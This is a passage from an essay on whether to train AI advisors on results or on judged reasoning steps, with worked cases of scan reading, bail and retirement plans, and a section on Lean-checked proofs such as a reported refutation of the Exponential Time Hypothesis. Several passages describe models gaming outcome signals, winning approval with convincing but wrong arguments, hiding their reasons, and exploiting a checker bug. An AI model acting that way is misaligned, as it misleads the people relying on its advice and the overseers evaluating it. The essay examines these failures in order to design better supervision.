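If the explanation reduces the share of harmful advice that doctors accept from 85% to about 81%, the explained model performs as well as the opaque one in the first row. But the hospital can't assume even this small improvement, since explanations hardly helped people tell right advice from wrong in the used-car and fact-checking experiments. The last row resembles the case of the lung radiologists, whose tool gave no explanations but circled spots they could examine.

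These acceptance rates may also be too optimistic. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people accepted 34% of the advice that would have corrected them and 20% of the advice that would have misled them. At those rates, the opaque model would achieve 85.0% and the explained one 84.1%. The opaque model would lose more than half of its advantage over the doctors, and the explained one would lose about half.

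The formulas compare finished systems, not training methods. Training on steps could raise or lower a model's accuracy, and it could make wrong answers easier or harder to notice. To find out which training method is better, a hospital has to try a model trained each way with its own doctors and count the correct decisions.

### The case for each form of supervision

The best argument for training on results is that experts can all be wrong about what good reasoning looks like, and results can correct them, as trials did for radical mastectomy. Experts may also fall behind the models they supervise. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) argues that as models approach human ability, human feedback may no longer contain enough information to improve them. If experts approved only reasoning they already understood, they might reject a better way of reading scans.

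People already rely on results in much of life. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow asks in *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) whether people board planes because they understand the physics or because flying has a strong safety record. But a safety record takes many flights to build, and it is weak evidence about a new design. The first passengers on a new design rely on engineers who checked the plane before takeoff.

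The best argument for training on steps is that some decisions have to be good before anyone has a record of results. Judging steps can also stop a model from getting good results in unacceptable ways. A loan model that uses nationality may predict repayment very well, so a developer who looked only at repayments would see an improvement. Past results may also not hold when conditions change, whereas an evaluator who understands the method may be able to foresee where it will fail.

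The case for using both process and outcome accountability is that they catch different mistakes. Results can expose a false belief that all the evaluators share, while evaluators can object to a harmful method before its results arrive. The tournament gives this view some support. Combining the two was better for accuracy than process accountability alone and better for sharing knowledge than outcome accountability alone, but it was not the best on every measure.

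If a developer rewards a model using the average of a score for its steps and a score for its results, training can encourage worse reasoning. For example, if both scores range from 0 to 1, a change that lowers the step score by 0.2 and raises the result score by 0.3 increases the reward by 0.05. Patil and colleagues describe a similar problem in people, who often concentrate on one of two competing goals and neglect the other.

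A developer can avoid this by treating acceptable steps as a requirement rather than something to trade away. Patil and colleagues give the example of some financial firms, which limit the risks that investment staff may take and then reward them for returns within those limits. Ought suggests a similar design for a business advisor. The advisor learns to propose actions that people judge in advance to be good, and a separate predictor of long-term results chooses among those that look about equally good. The predictor can still favor an action for a bad reason, but it can't introduce one that people would have rejected.

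Developers can also train on one signal and test with the other. A hospital could train a model on radiologists' judgments of its steps and then compare its diagnoses with biopsy results. Because those results played no part in training, a good score is stronger evidence that the model has learned to diagnose. The test loses some of its value if the developer keeps changing the model until it passes.

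### Applying the conditions to three advisors

Results make a good training signal for an AI advisor if they arrive soon, cost little to collect and are hard to game. Evaluators' judgments of the advisor's reasoning steps make a good signal if the evaluators can tell sound steps from unsound ones. If neither signal is good, training can't give people much reason to rely on the advisor, even if it writes well.

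Whether people are owed reasons mainly affects what they are shown and the procedure around the decision. It also limits how a developer can train the model, because people who are owed reasons must be given the true ones. A training method that teaches a model to hide its reasons is then unacceptable, even if the advice is accurate.

The table applies these conditions to three advisors.

| | Scan reading | Bail recommendation | Retirement plan |
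|---|---|---|---|
| When results arrive | Days to years, if the hospital follows up | Within months, but only for people released | After decades |
| How a model could game them | Relying on the make of scanner | Recommending jail in every doubtful case | Taking risks that pay off in most years |
| Who needs reasons | Mainly the doctor | The defendant and the judge | The client |
| What evaluators can judge | Whether a marked spot looks suspicious | Whether the record is right and the factors lawful | Arithmetic, fees and assumptions |
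| Main training signal | Confirmed diagnoses | Results for the prediction, judged steps for the recommendation | Judged steps |

For scans, the developer should train mainly on confirmed diagnoses from several hospitals, so that a shortcut that works at one hospital fails at another. The model should also mark where it found something, because a radiologist can check a location without knowing how the model chose it. If a hospital rarely learns what happened to its patients, as in the breast imaging department, the developer has to collect better data on outcomes or rely more on radiologists' judgments.

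Bail outcomes are known quickly, but only for defendants who are released. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those 700 miss court. If judges had released everyone, anywhere from 105 to 405 could have missed court, because nobody knows what the other 300 would have done. A model trained on the 700 can estimate how likely similar defendants are to return, but its estimates for people unlike them will depend on assumptions.

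A prediction doesn't determine who should go to jail, because someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail. Lawyers can assess the steps between the prediction and the recommendation, such as whether the model used a dismissed charge or whether its options included a less severe one. The defendant still needs a hearing and a judge who answers for the decision. Better training can't replace the hearing or the judge, because even an accurate model may use a file with a mistake that only the defendant can point out.

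A developer can't wait 30 years to learn whether a retirement plan worked, and even then luck would explain much of the result. But evaluators can check many of the plan's steps now. If $100,000 grows by 5% a year before fees, a fund that charges 1% leaves the client with about $324,000 after 30 years, while one that charges 0.2% leaves about $408,000. An evaluator who sees the model recommend the expensive fund can ask whether it offers the client anything worth the $84,000 difference.

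Some parts of the plan are harder for evaluators to judge. If it assumes that one country's shares will do unusually well, they may find the argument convincing without being able to tell whether it is right. Rewarding convincing arguments would then teach the model to win approval without being right, which is the effect Wen and colleagues looked for. The developer could instead train the model to give a range of possible returns and show what would happen to the plan if returns were poor.

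### Independent checking as a third route

Sometimes people can verify an answer without relying on the advisor's record or recognizing its reasoning. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can check that every step of a proof follows from accepted rules. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and it does not depend on how the model was trained.

*OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) uses a puzzle about switches to explain a problem called 3-SAT. Each rule in the puzzle names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The problem is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and each additional switch doubles the number.

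In 1999, the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time any method needs grows exponentially with the number of switches *n*, at least as fast as 2^(*cn*) for some fixed *c* above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI disproved it by finding a method whose time grows more slowly, and Lean checked the proof.

Experts accepted the result before most of them understood it. Fortnow hadn't personally verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast" (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). By then, Anthropic had released its own proof and two researchers had posted simpler ones, so Lean wasn't the only reason for confidence. Impagliazzo called OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, according to 许, and a working group plans to write a proof that people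 can fully follow. In Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a specialist presumes that another OpenAI proof is correct because a Lean version reportedly exists, but expects to need time to digest it.

Mathematicians also accept human proofs that they haven't fully understood. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits to giving up on some famous ones and trusting the authors and other readers. Even checking every step doesn't guarantee understanding. As a graduate student, Fortnow spent many hours going through a difficult proof line by line, but couldn't explain the intuition behind it when an advisor asked. A checker can verify each line, but people who want to build on the proof still have to find out why it works.

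People also have to check that the computer verified the right claim. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the statement Lean verified with the intended result and found that it was correct, though for a somewhat slower method than the one in the paper. Szeider also calculated that the paper's method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store, so the proof settles a question about how difficulty grows but doesn't help anyone solve an actual puzzle faster.

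The checker itself can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean prove that empty text was the same as non-empty text, a contradiction from which anyone can prove anything. Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report, and fixed the remaining fault within five days. Such a bug would matter more if a developer used the checker to train a model, because training would reward any false proof that exploited it.

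Cost used to be the main obstacle to checking proofs this way, but it has fallen sharply. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from a rule of thumb that putting one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form a computer can check takes 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, a 166-page OpenAI paper would need

40 × 20 × 166 = 132,800 hours of work

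OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The comparison is rough because it compares hours of human labor with hours of computing, but the saving is clearly very large.

Some steps that people find obvious are still hard to write in Lean. One example in Fortnow's post *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) is showing that a computer can quickly carry out a few simple operations on strings of 0s and 1s. Fortnow hadn't mentioned this step when explaining the proof to readers in 2025. But before the post appeared, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result in the same area, and Fortnow wondered whether readers should ignore the post.

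Making checking easier won't solve the problem for most professional advice, because nobody can define exactly what would make the advice correct and then prove from agreed premises that it meets that definition. A scan doesn't logically imply that a patient has cancer, since two patients with identical scans can have different diseases. Whether a defendant should go free depends partly on values that people dispute. Even flawless reasoning about a retirement plan starts from guesses about inflation, future returns and how long the client will live.

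Programs can still check parts of such advice, including whether a drug dose is within the approved range, whether a court case cited in a bail recommendation exists, and whether $100,000 growing at 4% a year becomes about $324,000 after 30 years. They can't confirm that 4% is a reasonable assumption.
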